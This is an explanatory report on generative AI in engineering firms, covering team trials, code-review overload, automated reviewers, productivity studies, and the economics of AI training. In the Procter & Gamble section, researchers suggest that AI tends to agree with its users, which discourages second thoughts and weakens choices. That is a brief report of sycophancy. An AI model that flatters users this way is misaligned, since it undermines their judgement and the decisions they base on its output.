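| Who worked on the proposal | Quality, against one person without AI (standard deviations) | Average length | Share among the best 10% |
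|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 381 words | 5.8% |
| A pair without AI | +0.24 | 412 words | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 886 words | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | +0.39 | 925 words | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. AI seemed to help pairs less than it helped individuals, and the difference between pairs with and without AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI could also be due to chance.

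Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose market-focused ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Among people who rarely developed products, those working alone with AI scored 0.32 higher than those working alone without it.

A structural engineer with a chatbot might likewise produce a sensible first idea for a building's ventilation, which could save a meeting early in a project. But the evaluators at Procter & Gamble judged ideas, and a sensible idea may still call for ducts that don't fit between the beams. A ventilation engineer still has to check it, and may now receive such drafts from people who would once have asked the engineer before drafting anything.

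Those drafts will probably be long. In the trial, proposals written with AI had more than twice as many words, while their quality rose by about a third of a standard deviation. Longer proposals take more work to read, but the trial did not count this time because the evaluators had no time limit.

AI users were also worse at picking their best idea. Everyone developed five ideas and picked one to work up in detail. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The AI users' final proposals were still better because all five of their ideas had improved. The researchers suggest that AI tends to agree with its users, which discourages second thoughts, or that people know less about ideas they did not fully work out themselves. A firm that uses AI to generate design options might therefore benefit from having two people choose between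 them without it.

Procter & Gamble let the pairs decide how to use the tool. At Gap, Farach and colleagues had pairs follow a set procedure for using AI together, and those pairs wrote fewer and worse documents.

### Giving the tool to whole teams

In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram, Biemann and Puranam (2026) tested what happens when a whole team has the same assistant, which Dillon and colleagues could not test. The trial covered 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. The researchers randomly chose which teams got an assistant loaded with the firm's own knowledge and which worked as usual.

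After three months, employees with the assistant had become significantly more central in the firm's networks, meaning they had more connections with colleagues and exchanged knowledge more often. This may seem surprising, since people who can ask an assistant have less need to ask each other.

The effects differed by role, with specialists becoming more sought after as sources of knowledge and generalists gaining most in the number of projects they carried out. The specialists were technical support staff and the generalists were sales staff, according to another version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*.

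The researchers think the assistant makes individuals more valuable as sources of knowledge. They are less sure why collaboration grew. One version of the paper proposes that the assistant frees up time for collaboration, and the other that it makes collaboration easier. Another possible explanation is that sales staff who handle more projects bring more technical questions to the specialists. This would be good for the firm until the specialists ran out of time, when questions would start to wait in a queue like the reviewer's.

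The researchers randomised 42 teams rather than 316 individuals, so the results are less certain than a sample of 316 would usually give. Sales and support staff also share less finished work than engineers do. Still, the trial is the best sign that giving a whole team the same tool may change how its members work together. The scattered licences in Dillon and colleagues' trial did not have that effect.

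Another trial, registered as *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, is due to run until February 2027. It will measure how often people with AI consult their teammates and supervisors, and at what point in their work. Asking a question before drafting can prevent an error that a reviewer would otherwise have to find.

### What happened to code review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how a larger flow of work affects the people who check it. The study looked at a business software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

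The company came close to the target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. The gains were similar across seniority levels, but they were larger in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools.

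Each reviewer's load doubled. In the queue example, a reviewer with twice the work would never catch up, so the reviews had to change. Within months, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and a larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals with no comment.

The share of changes that developers later undid and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat. An optimistic explanation is that many human reviews had caught little, or that the automated ones caught as much. But some damage takes longer to appear, such as code that works but nobody on the team understands. Developers also learn from one another through reviews, and an approval without comment teaches the author very little.

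Vendors report much worse results. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Faros AI sells software that tracks engineering teams, so alarming figures help its business.

| Change from lowest to highest AI use (vendor data) | Faros AI's figure |
|---|---|
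| Merged pull requests per developer | +16% |
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Monthly incidents, such as outages | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

The review times look a lot like the queue example, where 15% more work quadrupled the delay. Larger pull requests also take longer to read, so queueing and pull request size probably both contributed.

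The incident figures are harder to believe. If monthly incidents rose by 58% and merged pull requests by 16%, incidents per pull request should have risen by roughly a third, not the reported 243%, assuming that teams stayed about the same size. Faros AI calculated changes team by team, and going from one incident to four is a 300% rise, so a few small teams may have pulled up the figure. There was also no comparison group, so the effects of anything else that changed during the two years, such as staff cuts or tighter deadlines, would be attributed to AI.

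LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams, reports that pull requests written with AI help merge at less than half the rate of those written without it (discussed in Lines, *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*). Reviewers might be rejecting poor code, or developers might be opening more experimental pull requests that they never mean to merge.

### Delivery stability

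Google's DORA research programme surveys technology workers every year about how their teams deliver software. It defines stability as how rarely released changes fail and need fixing. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* quotes DORA's 2024 finding that each 25-point rise in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower stability. By 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability, according to Google Cloud (2025).

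DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. They describe AI as an amplifier that strengthens good organisations and worsens the problems of struggling ones. In a passage quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, they estimate that people who use more AI report greater effectiveness and higher code quality, but about the same amount of friction in their work.

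Faros AI disputes the idea that good practices protect a team, because it saw the same decline in organisations that had performed well before AI. Neither side has strong evidence. DORA relies on what people say about their own teams, and Faros AI, which has something to sell, relies on a before-and-after comparison. He et al. have the most careful data, but they studied only one company, where conditions were favourable.

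The evidence that AI adds to reviewers' workload is fairly strong, since it comes from an independent study as well as from vendors, but the evidence that AI makes the finished software worse is mixed.

Google Cloud found that teams gained from AI when they could change one part of a system without disturbing the others and got quick feedback, while teams with tightly connected systems and slow processes gained little or nothing. Most buildings and machines are tightly connected. Moving a column can affect the foundation, the ducts and the fire escape, and each may be the responsibility of a different engineer, so an engineer who can redraw a floor plan in an hour could create days of work for three colleagues.

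Reviewers may also dislike the change. The software engineers Vella and Blincoe surveyed said AI had made them more productive, but many also said it had become harder to concentrate and the work took more mental effort. Checking other people's generated drafts all day is probably more tiring than checking one's own.

### Four companies that make embedded software

Embedded software runs inside a device such as a car's brake controller. Like physically engineered products, it often has to meet safety standards and stay in use for a decade or more. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior engineers from four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery.

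Adoption was uneven within the companies as well as between them. One engineer said some parts of the organisation were "far ahead" while IT policies still blocked others. At the machinery company, departments ran their own experiments and did not always know what the others had learned.

The engineers gave several reasons for the gap. At the electronics company, developers hesitated to try AI tools because learning them made people look less productive by the company's measures. At the machinery company, leaders wanted staff to adopt AI but gave teams too little support or authority to do it. He et al. cite earlier research that similarly found managers undermined the gains they wanted by raising expectations without giving people time to learn.

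An engineer at the communications company said that it needed people to direct AI agents, but that its domain experts had no training for this. Sun and Staron conclude that such skill gaps limit how far companies can scale AI-augmented workflows. This is among the most direct evidence on the question, but it consists of the opinions of ten people whom the researchers invited because they were already working on AI. The researchers did not measure how much the gaps held the companies back.

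Some of the companies were trying to make their results depend less on individual engineers' skill. The energy control company kept a shared set of instructions for its AI tools so that everyone's generated code followed the same style. The electronics company was requiring all its internal tools to support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. It had also found that a model did much better with access to the compiler, the program that turns code into a form the device can run, because the model could then correct its own mistakes.

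Measures like these should help reviewers most. A beginner's draft that has already compiled and follows the team's format takes less time to check, even if the beginner has learned nothing about prompting. The measures do not help when the beginner has misunderstood a requirement.

### Whether agents can take over the checking

Agents could also do much of the reviewing. If an agent caught routine faults and halved the time a person needs for each review, the reviewer in the queue example could handle 24 items a week. With 11.5 items arriving each week, the average time per item would fall from two weeks to 1/(24 − 11.5), or 0.08 of a week, less than half a working day.

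Software teams are already handing code review to agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers overtook human ones, and undone changes did not increase. Faros AI reports that agents now review a quarter of pull requests in its data, up from none a year earlier. One of Sun and Staron's interviewees compared agents to compilers. Engineers trust compilers without inspecting every instruction they produce, and most no longer think of that as giving up control.

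The comparison is imperfect because a compiler only has to preserve a program's meaning, which anyone can test, while a design reviewer also has to judge whether the brief was right. An agent that misread the brief while drafting may misread it again while checking, as a model did with Kim and colleagues' gripper. Using a different model as the checker would help, though models with similar training may miss the same errors.

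Embedded software companies also have a problem with records. An interviewee in Sun and Staron's study said that a car maker can rebuild its software environment from fifteen years ago but can't store a language model that way. The vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time the company needs it, and the same prompt can give a different answer each time. The interviewees did not know how to certify a system of agents while the models kept changing.

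Better tools may overcome these technical objections, but the argument from responsibility does not depend on accuracy. The ACEC Research Institute considers the signing engineer responsible however the firm used AI, and an AI agent has no licence that could be revoked. A person therefore has to sign, and anyone who signs without reviewing the work accepts a risk they cannot judge.

A vendor or an insurer might one day agree to pay for an AI agent's mistakes, but rules about who may approve a bridge exist mainly to protect the people who cross it. Those rules could change if agents had a long record of catching more faults than people do. Regulators seem unlikely to move quickly, since serious structural failures are rare and a convincing record would take many years to collect.

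Compulsory human checks also become harder to justify as the tools improve. In the economic model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), requiring people to validate AI output encourages firms to adopt AI when errors are common and checks are cheap, but discourages them when errors are rare and checks are expensive. Careful engineers will also find it hard to stay careful after reviewing a hundred good designs in a row.

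Sun and Staron's interviewees favoured a compromise in which the amount of human review depends on the risk. They were willing to skip review for documentation, generated tests and software versions that would never go into a product, but thought it essential for anything that affects safety or legal compliance.

Amdahl's formula shows how much faster work can get under this compromise. Suppose 10% of the time a job takes goes to judgement that only the responsible engineer can give. If agents did everything else instantly, the job would be ten times faster. If that judgement takes 30%, the limit is a little over three times. Agents can lower the percentage by running routine calculations and pointing the engineer to the doubtful parts, but the engineer still has to understand the design well enough to sign it.

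The limit also applies to the whole firm. If two licensed engineers can each sign off 12 designs a week, the firm can deliver at most 24, however many drafts everyone else produces. Teaching more staff to generate drafts would only leave more designs waiting for sign-off. The firm would gain more by training the other staff to produce drafts that are quick to check, and by preparing some of them to sign off designs themselves.

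## What training is worth to a firm and who pays for it

Engineers aren't billing clients while they learn to write drafts that are quick to check or to sign off designs themselves. To decide whether the training is worth that time, a firm needs some idea of how much more a whole company produces with AI and how much of that gain depends on training. Economists have measured the overall gain better than the part that depends on training, and mostly for technology older than generative tools.

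### Productivity at firms that use AI

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) combines company accounts with the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 US ones, covering 2019 to 2024. A firm counted as an AI user if a senior manager said that it used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of the business. This includes both a firm that forecast demand with a machine-learning model in 2019 and one that gave its engineers ChatGPT in 2024.

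Firms that used AI had about 16% higher turnover per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. But they were also richer, invested more, and were more likely to track their performance against formal targets, and any of these could raise productivity without AI. The researchers therefore used an instrument, which is something that affects a firm's productivity only by influencing whether it uses AI.

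The researchers used AI adoption by similar US firms as an instrument for AI adoption by EU firms. They matched each EU firm with the five closest US firms in the same sector and size class, based on investment per employee, whether the firm had issued bonds or shares, whether it had introduced new products or processes, and whether it tracked formal targets. If at least three of the five US firms used AI, the researchers treated the EU firm as an AI user, whether or not it actually used AI. US firms make their choices under US conditions, so those choices should not reflect anything specific to Europe.

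EU firms with AI-using American counterparts had 4% higher turnover per employee, after the researchers allowed for profits, debt, total assets and growth in fixed assets. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the true figure could be from under 1% to about 8%. Value added, which is turnover minus what a firm buys from others, was 3.4% higher. The firms employed no fewer people, so the gain did not come from cutting jobs.

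Only the larger firms gained.

| Employees | Effect of AI on turnover per employee | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | −5.9% | 6.8 |
| 10–49 | −4.1% | 4.6 |
| 50–249 | +4.0% | 2.4 |
| 250 or more | +7.9% | 2.4 |

The results for the two smallest groups could easily be due to chance, and the result for medium-sized firms is borderline. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that large firms can spread the cost of fitting AI into their systems and already have the data and technical staff. An engineering consultancy with 100 people is a medium-sized firm, so the evidence of a gain for it is weak.

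Some of the 4% is probably an effect of good management, because of how the instrument matches EU firms with American ones. Within a sector and size class, the match depends mainly on the EU firm's own investment, financing, innovation and target-tracking, and the main comparison doesn't hold those four things constant. A well-run EU firm therefore tends to be matched with well-run American firms, which tend to use AI, so the estimated effect of AI includes some of the effect of good management.

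A newer survey of around 6,000 firms, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, is less encouraging. About 70% of the firms used AI to some degree in December 2025, but only 7% used it significantly, and on average users were no more productive than non-users. The exception was firms in information technology and research, where even light users were more likely to report higher productivity. The researchers used reported changes in turnover and staff to measure whether productivity was rising, while Aldasoro and colleagues compared its level. Both results fit a small average gain from AI so far, mostly at firms that were already well placed.

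### What the 5.9% figure for training means

Aldasoro and colleagues also tested whether AI helps more at firms that spend more on training. Their estimate has this form:

$$\ln(\text{turnover per employee}) = 0.035\,A + 0.019\,T + 0.059\,(A\times T) + \text{controls}$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a firm classed as an AI user based on its American counterparts, and 0 for other firms. $T$ is the firm's spending on staff training in the last financial year, as a percentage of its total assets. The effect of AI is therefore about 3.5% at a firm that spends nothing on training and 9.4% at a firm that spends 1% of its assets on it, a difference of 5.9 percentage points.

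The estimated 5.9% gain is for extra training spending equal to 1% of a firm's assets, not for a 1% larger training budget. If a firm that spends 0.5% of its assets on training raises that budget by 1%, it spends 0.505% of its assets, and AI's estimated effect rises by about 0.03 percentage points.

One percent of assets is also a lot of money for many firms. The typical AI user in the data had assets of about €44 million, so it would have to spend an extra €440,000 a year. A steelworks would need to spend far more, while a design consultancy that rents its office and owns little except computers might reach one percent with a few short courses.

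The researchers ran the same test on other kinds of spending.

| Extra spending equal to 1% of assets | Points added to AI's effect on productivity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Software, data and IT networks | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Reorganising business processes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Land and buildings | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Machinery and equipment | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Research and development | −0.5 | 0.5 |

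Training has the highest estimate, but its standard error means the true figure could be as low as 1 or as high as 11. The estimate also covers all staff training, including courses unrelated to AI. Nobody assigned firms to train more, so the figure may partly reflect the kind of firm that can afford to.

A rough check suggests that the estimate overstates the return on training. Take a firm with 100 employees, €20 million in assets (an invented figure) and turnover of €180,000 per employee, which is typical of AI users in the data. Raising its training spending by one percentage point of assets would cost €200,000 and bring in about €1.06 million in extra turnover every year. Turnover isn't profit, but if training reliably did this, firms would already be doing much more of it. The table supports the weaker claim that AI pays off better at firms that also spend on their people and data.

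### Why output can fall before it rises

Training and reorganisation cost money before they bring any in. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this affects productivity figures when a technology as broad as computing arrives.

Suppose a firm's engineers each spend four hours of a 40-hour week learning a new tool and rewriting procedures. Their billed work falls by a tenth while their wages stay the same, so measured output per hour also falls by a tenth. The firm has gained valuable know-how and better procedures, but accountants don't record these as output. Later the engineers use the know-how to produce more, and because it was never recorded as an investment, productivity looks better than it is. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping and then climbing past its starting point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that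 counting the unrecorded investment that goes with computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

In that model, bad measurement accounts for much of the dip. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found real losses as well. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use got 1.33% less output from the same inputs. Half-finished goods piled up, plants bought more robots and some shed workers. An instrumental-variable estimate put the loss at about 44%, but it applies only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers don't consider it typical.

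Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was later associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. That figure covers only plants that survived the early losses, so it somewhat overstates the benefit across all plants that tried AI.

Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. An engineering firm could make the same mistake if it dropped independent calculation checks because a new tool seemed to make them unnecessary.

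The AI in those plants mostly made predictions, for example to forecast demand or spot defects, and it had to fit around machinery. A chat assistant is much easier to install, so the dip should be shallower and shorter, though it may not vanish. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of US workers by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which 19% of those who used AI at work said tasks took longer because they were still learning.

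A firm that judges a course by its first-quarter results may therefore give up too early. But any failed project can be mistaken for the early dip in a J-curve, so it helps to decide before the course what should improve and by when.

### What managers do with the tools

Part of the difference between firms comes from managers. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys that followed more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. After adjusting for personal characteristics and other workplace practices, employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least several times a week, a much larger difference than for any other workplace feature.

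The same people answered both questions, though, and someone who uses AI every day is more likely to have read the firm's AI policy. Firms where AI is obviously useful are also more likely to write a policy. The true effect of a strategy on AI use is therefore probably well below 27 points.

Makridis also found that useful feedback from managers was the most consistent predictor of whether people thought a strategy was clear. This suggests that employees learn what the firm wants more from everyday conversations than from a policy document. Telling a structural engineer that it's fine to draft load tables with the tool, provided someone checks them against the brief, probably makes the strategy clearer than a page of principles would.

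Frequent AI use without a clear strategy went with more burnout. The pattern was strongest among people who changed employers during the surveys, and a clear strategy at the new employer offset most of it. This comparison follows the same people across two workplaces, so personality is a less likely explanation, although people don't change jobs at random. Frequent users who trusted their leaders also reported larger productivity gains, though nobody measured those gains. Makridis works for Gallup, which sells advice on managing staff.

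Since 2024, most of the growth in frequent use has come from occasional users who started using AI more. By mid-2025, about one in three occasional users made that change from one period to the next. A firm planning a course may therefore gain more by helping people who already use AI occasionally than by persuading those who have never used it.

Managers also have to find where AI is worth using. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. The researchers gave some of them information about how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the others did, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue.

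The revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so the typical startup gained far less than that average suggests. A startup can also rearrange its whole workflow in a week, while a bridge designer has to keep to contracts, standards and a licensed engineer's signature. Even so, examples from similar firms cost much less than a course for all staff, and they could show a manager that the slow part of a job is one AI hasn't reached yet.

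Firms in the euro-area survey underestimated the share of comparable competitors that had invested in AI by 18 percentage points on average, according to Ferrando and colleagues. When researchers gave a random group of firms the real figures, those firms raised their planned AI investment by nearly two percentage points. However, firms that invest to keep up with competitors don't necessarily invest well.

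### How long a course takes to pay for itself

Nobody seems to have published the return on AI training at an engineering firm, but a simple calculation using only illustrative numbers can show which assumptions matter.

A firm sends 100 engineers, whose time is worth $100 an hour, on a 16-hour course. The course costs 100 × 16 × $100, or $160,000, in their time. The number who regularly use the generative AI tool then rises from 40 to 60. Each of the 20 new users saves two hours a week, and half of the saved time becomes useful output, worth 20 × 2 × 0.5 × $100, or $2,000 a week. The firm recovers its money after 80 working weeks, or about 21 months at 46 working weeks a year.

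The hourly rate makes no difference, because it appears in both the cost and the gain:

$$\text{weeks to pay back}=\frac{\text{people trained}\times\text{hours of training}}{\text{new regular users}\times\text{hours saved a week}\times\text{useful share}}$$

Engineers' pay rate doesn't affect how long a firm takes to recover the cost of training them, unless the firm also pays for something other than their time, such as a trainer.

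| Change to the example | Weeks to pay back |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Train only the 60 engineers who were not regular users | 48 |
| Each new user saves three hours a week | 53 |
| Each new user saves eight hours a week | 20 |
| The 40 existing users also save an extra half hour a week | 53 |
| Only ten engineers become regular users | 160 |
| A quarter of the saved time becomes useful output | 160 |
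| A trainer charges $40,000 | 100 |

The three and eight hours come from a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of workers in 11 euro-area countries. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), the median AI user reported saving three hours a week. Those who used AI to write or debug code reported the most, almost eight. People tend to overestimate such savings, so two hours is a reasonable guess for engineers who don't mainly write code.

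The ECB economists add that saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce more. The half in the example allows for saved time that isn't used this way and for work stuck waiting for review. If the firm's reviewers already have no spare time, a course in drafting may never pay for itself.

The example also assumes that skills last. If the tools change so much that the course is worthless after a year, the firm gets back at most $104,000 (52 weeks at $2,000) and loses at least $56,000.

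A gentler assumption is that the gain halves each year. The firm then keeps earning something indefinitely, but the weekly sums shrink so fast that they add up to only about $150,000:

$$2000\times\frac{52}{\ln 2}\approx 150{,}000$$

With these numbers, the course never pays for itself. If each new user saved three hours instead of two, it would pay for itself, but after 93 weeks rather than 53.

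Losing trained engineers does much less damage. If 15% of them leave each year, the wait grows from 80 weeks to 92. Managers who worry about losing trained staff to a competitor are probably worrying about the smaller risk, at least for a skill that dates quickly.

The firm might also have gained those 20 users without a course. Take-up among US architecture and engineering workers roughly doubled in the 18 months to early 2026, as far as anyone knows mostly without formal training. If all 20 would have become regular users a year later without the course, it adds one year of gains, again worth $104,000.

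Short courses therefore look much better than long ones. A four-hour course that produced the same 20 users would pay back in 20 weeks. A ten-minute course that added 15 users, in line with the rise among the law students, would pay back in little more than a week, but a firm where most engineers already use the tools can't expect to add that many. For skills that go out of date quickly, a couple of hours whenever the tool changes makes more sense than two full days at the start. Longer sessions could teach engineers to specify tasks and check results, skills that should stay useful for longer.

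The calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes, which could outweigh everything it includes. A course that helps engineers catch one load missing from a design before the steel arrives might be worth more than years of saved hours. But training could also cost the firm far more than $160,000 if it makes engineers trust fluent answers, as the prompting overview seems to have done to the consultants.

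A firm can replace most of these guesses with its own data. Since it can't train everyone at once, it can randomly choose which teams go first and compare them with the teams still waiting. After three months, it should measure how much finished work the teams delivered as well as how many people use the tool.

### Why a firm would pay for skills that engineers can take elsewhere

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker gave the standard argument against firms paying for such training. In the example, each new regular user produces $100 more a week. If the skill is equally useful to every other employer, a competitor can offer that engineer up to $100 a week more. The firm has to match the offer or lose the engineer, so it keeps none of the gain and can't recover the $1,600 it spent on training. In Becker's theory, firms pay only for skills that are useless elsewhere. Workers pay for general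 training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn, as apprentices do.

Courses in generative tools vary in how general they are. The habit of giving ChatGPT complete context is useful at almost any employer. Practice with Siemens's agent is useful wherever people program Siemens controllers. Knowing how the tool handles one firm's templates and component library is of little use elsewhere, so even Becker would expect the firm to pay for that training.

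But firms do pay for general training. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained why in the late 1990s, partly from the example of German apprenticeships. What a firm earns from a worker with $\tau$ hours of training is

$$\text{profit}=f(\tau)-w(\tau)-c(\tau)$$

where $f$ is what the worker produces, $w$ is the wage and $c$ is the cost of the training. In Becker's world, each extra hour of training raises $w$ by as much as $f$, so the firm only loses the cost. Acemoglu and Pischke pointed out that wages usually rise by less than output. Changing jobs takes effort, and other employers can't easily tell who is well trained. The firm keeps the difference, and it is worth training people up to the point where one more hour costs as much as the firm's share of the extra output.

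AI skill fits this explanation quite well. An engineer who directs agents carefully looks much the same on a CV as one who pastes in whatever the tool produces, so competitors will hesitate to pay extra for the careful one. That could change if employers come to trust a certificate or test.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that average pay was 3.3% higher, and value added per employee 3.4% higher, at firms with AI-using counterparts. If wages make up about 60% of value added, workers got roughly three-fifths of the gain and the firm kept the rest. These estimates are rough and concern AI use in general, but a firm that keeps two-fifths of a gain still has a reason to train people. In the payback example, sharing the gain this way would lengthen the payback period from 80 weeks to 200, so the course would have to be much shorter or better targeted.

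### What workers would give up for training

The New York Fed survey comes close to a direct test of whether workers would pay for training. Respondents whose employers offered no AI training reported what share of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. About 61% would give up nothing, so the median is zero. Around 20% would give up as much as a tenth, and 19% would give up more, for an average of 11.4%.

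Those who already had access were instead asked what raise they would need to move to an identical job without it. The average was 24.2% and the median 15%. Liberty Street Economics suggests the two groups' answers may differ because people demand more to give up a benefit than they would pay to get it, and because employers offer training mostly where AI is useful. All these answers are hypothetical, and someone who says they would sacrifice a tenth of their salary might not do it.

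Even a small part of these amounts would cover a course. The $1,600 in the example is 1.3% of a year's salary for an engineer who earns $120,000. But most workers would not accept any pay cut, so a firm that leaves training to its staff will probably end up with a few trained enthusiasts and a majority with no training.

The people most willing to pay for training were younger, had no college degree or had been in their job for less than a year. Experienced engineers with degrees are likely to be among the least willing, because they have fewer years left to use the skill and many will doubt that they need it. They are also less likely to leave, so the firm can expect to keep the gains from training them. A firm therefore has more reason to pay for training its long-serving engineers than for training anyone else.

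In the same survey, 38% of employed people said that AI training was important to them, but only 15.9% said that their employer offered it. Fear of losing trained staff may explain some of this gap, but a simpler reason is that employers that don't provide AI tools have little reason to run a course. In the survey, 37% said their workplace didn't offer the tools and another 11% said it banned them. If none of these workplaces provided training, about three in ten of the remaining workers were offered it.

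### What euro-area firms plan to do

If Becker were right about AI skills, firms would complain that they lacked them and wait for someone else to supply them. The first prediction holds among euro-area firms that made moderate use of AI or less, where 25% cited a lack of AI skills, the most common obstacle. The share was 26% in industry, 25% in construction and 28% among firms with 50 to 250 employees. Only 9% said that AI cost more than it was worth.

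In the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* (2026), 46% of firms said in May and June that they planned to train current employees in AI over the next 12 months, while 49% planned to buy AI tools and 12% planned to hire AI specialists. Among firms with any of these plans, 72% expected to use their own money.

A plan to train staff doesn't commit a firm to much, since a firm that shows its staff one vendor video could fairly say that it trained them. Another 38% planned none of the investments on the list. According to Cyprus Mail, the ECB economists suggest that some managers may not be interested, since 34% of managers who didn't use AI said they had no interest in it. This points to a different problem from Becker's, because a manager who sees no use for AI won't pay for training even if every trained engineer promises to stay.

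Small firms have the least reason to pay for training alone. Aldasoro and colleagues found no gain from AI in firms with fewer than 50 employees, and large firms were more likely than small ones to plan training. A five-person structural practice can't spare someone to write a course, so its staff would have to learn from material written for others. Professional bodies could write courses more cheaply for many practices at once. Many US states already require licensed engineers to complete some continuing education. If an AI course counts towards those hours, the engineer spends no extra time on it, which removes the only cost counted in the example.

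There is also a case for public funding, because some of the benefit of general training goes to the next employer and firms don't take that into account. The case is stronger for people between jobs and staff of small firms than for engineers at large companies, many of which would train them anyway.

It probably makes sense for most engineering firms to pay for short courses and all training on their own projects, and to give engineers working time for both. A long general qualification, which an engineer might use for a career move, is easier to share, with the firm paying the fees and the engineer studying on some evenings.

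### The AI literacy rule in Europe

The EU's AI Act has included a rule on staff knowledge since February 2025. As first written, Article 4 required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do what they could to give the staff who work with those systems enough understanding of AI. How much was enough depended on what the staff already knew and how the organisation used the system. The article did not require a set number of training hours, an exam or a certificate.

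In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to lift this duty from firms and have the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy instead. An amended version of the Act came into force in July 2026. Much of the advice that training companies circulate still describes the original article, so a firm should check the current wording before buying a course to comply with the law. Even the original article required much less skill than an engineer needs to find a missing load in a generated frame model.
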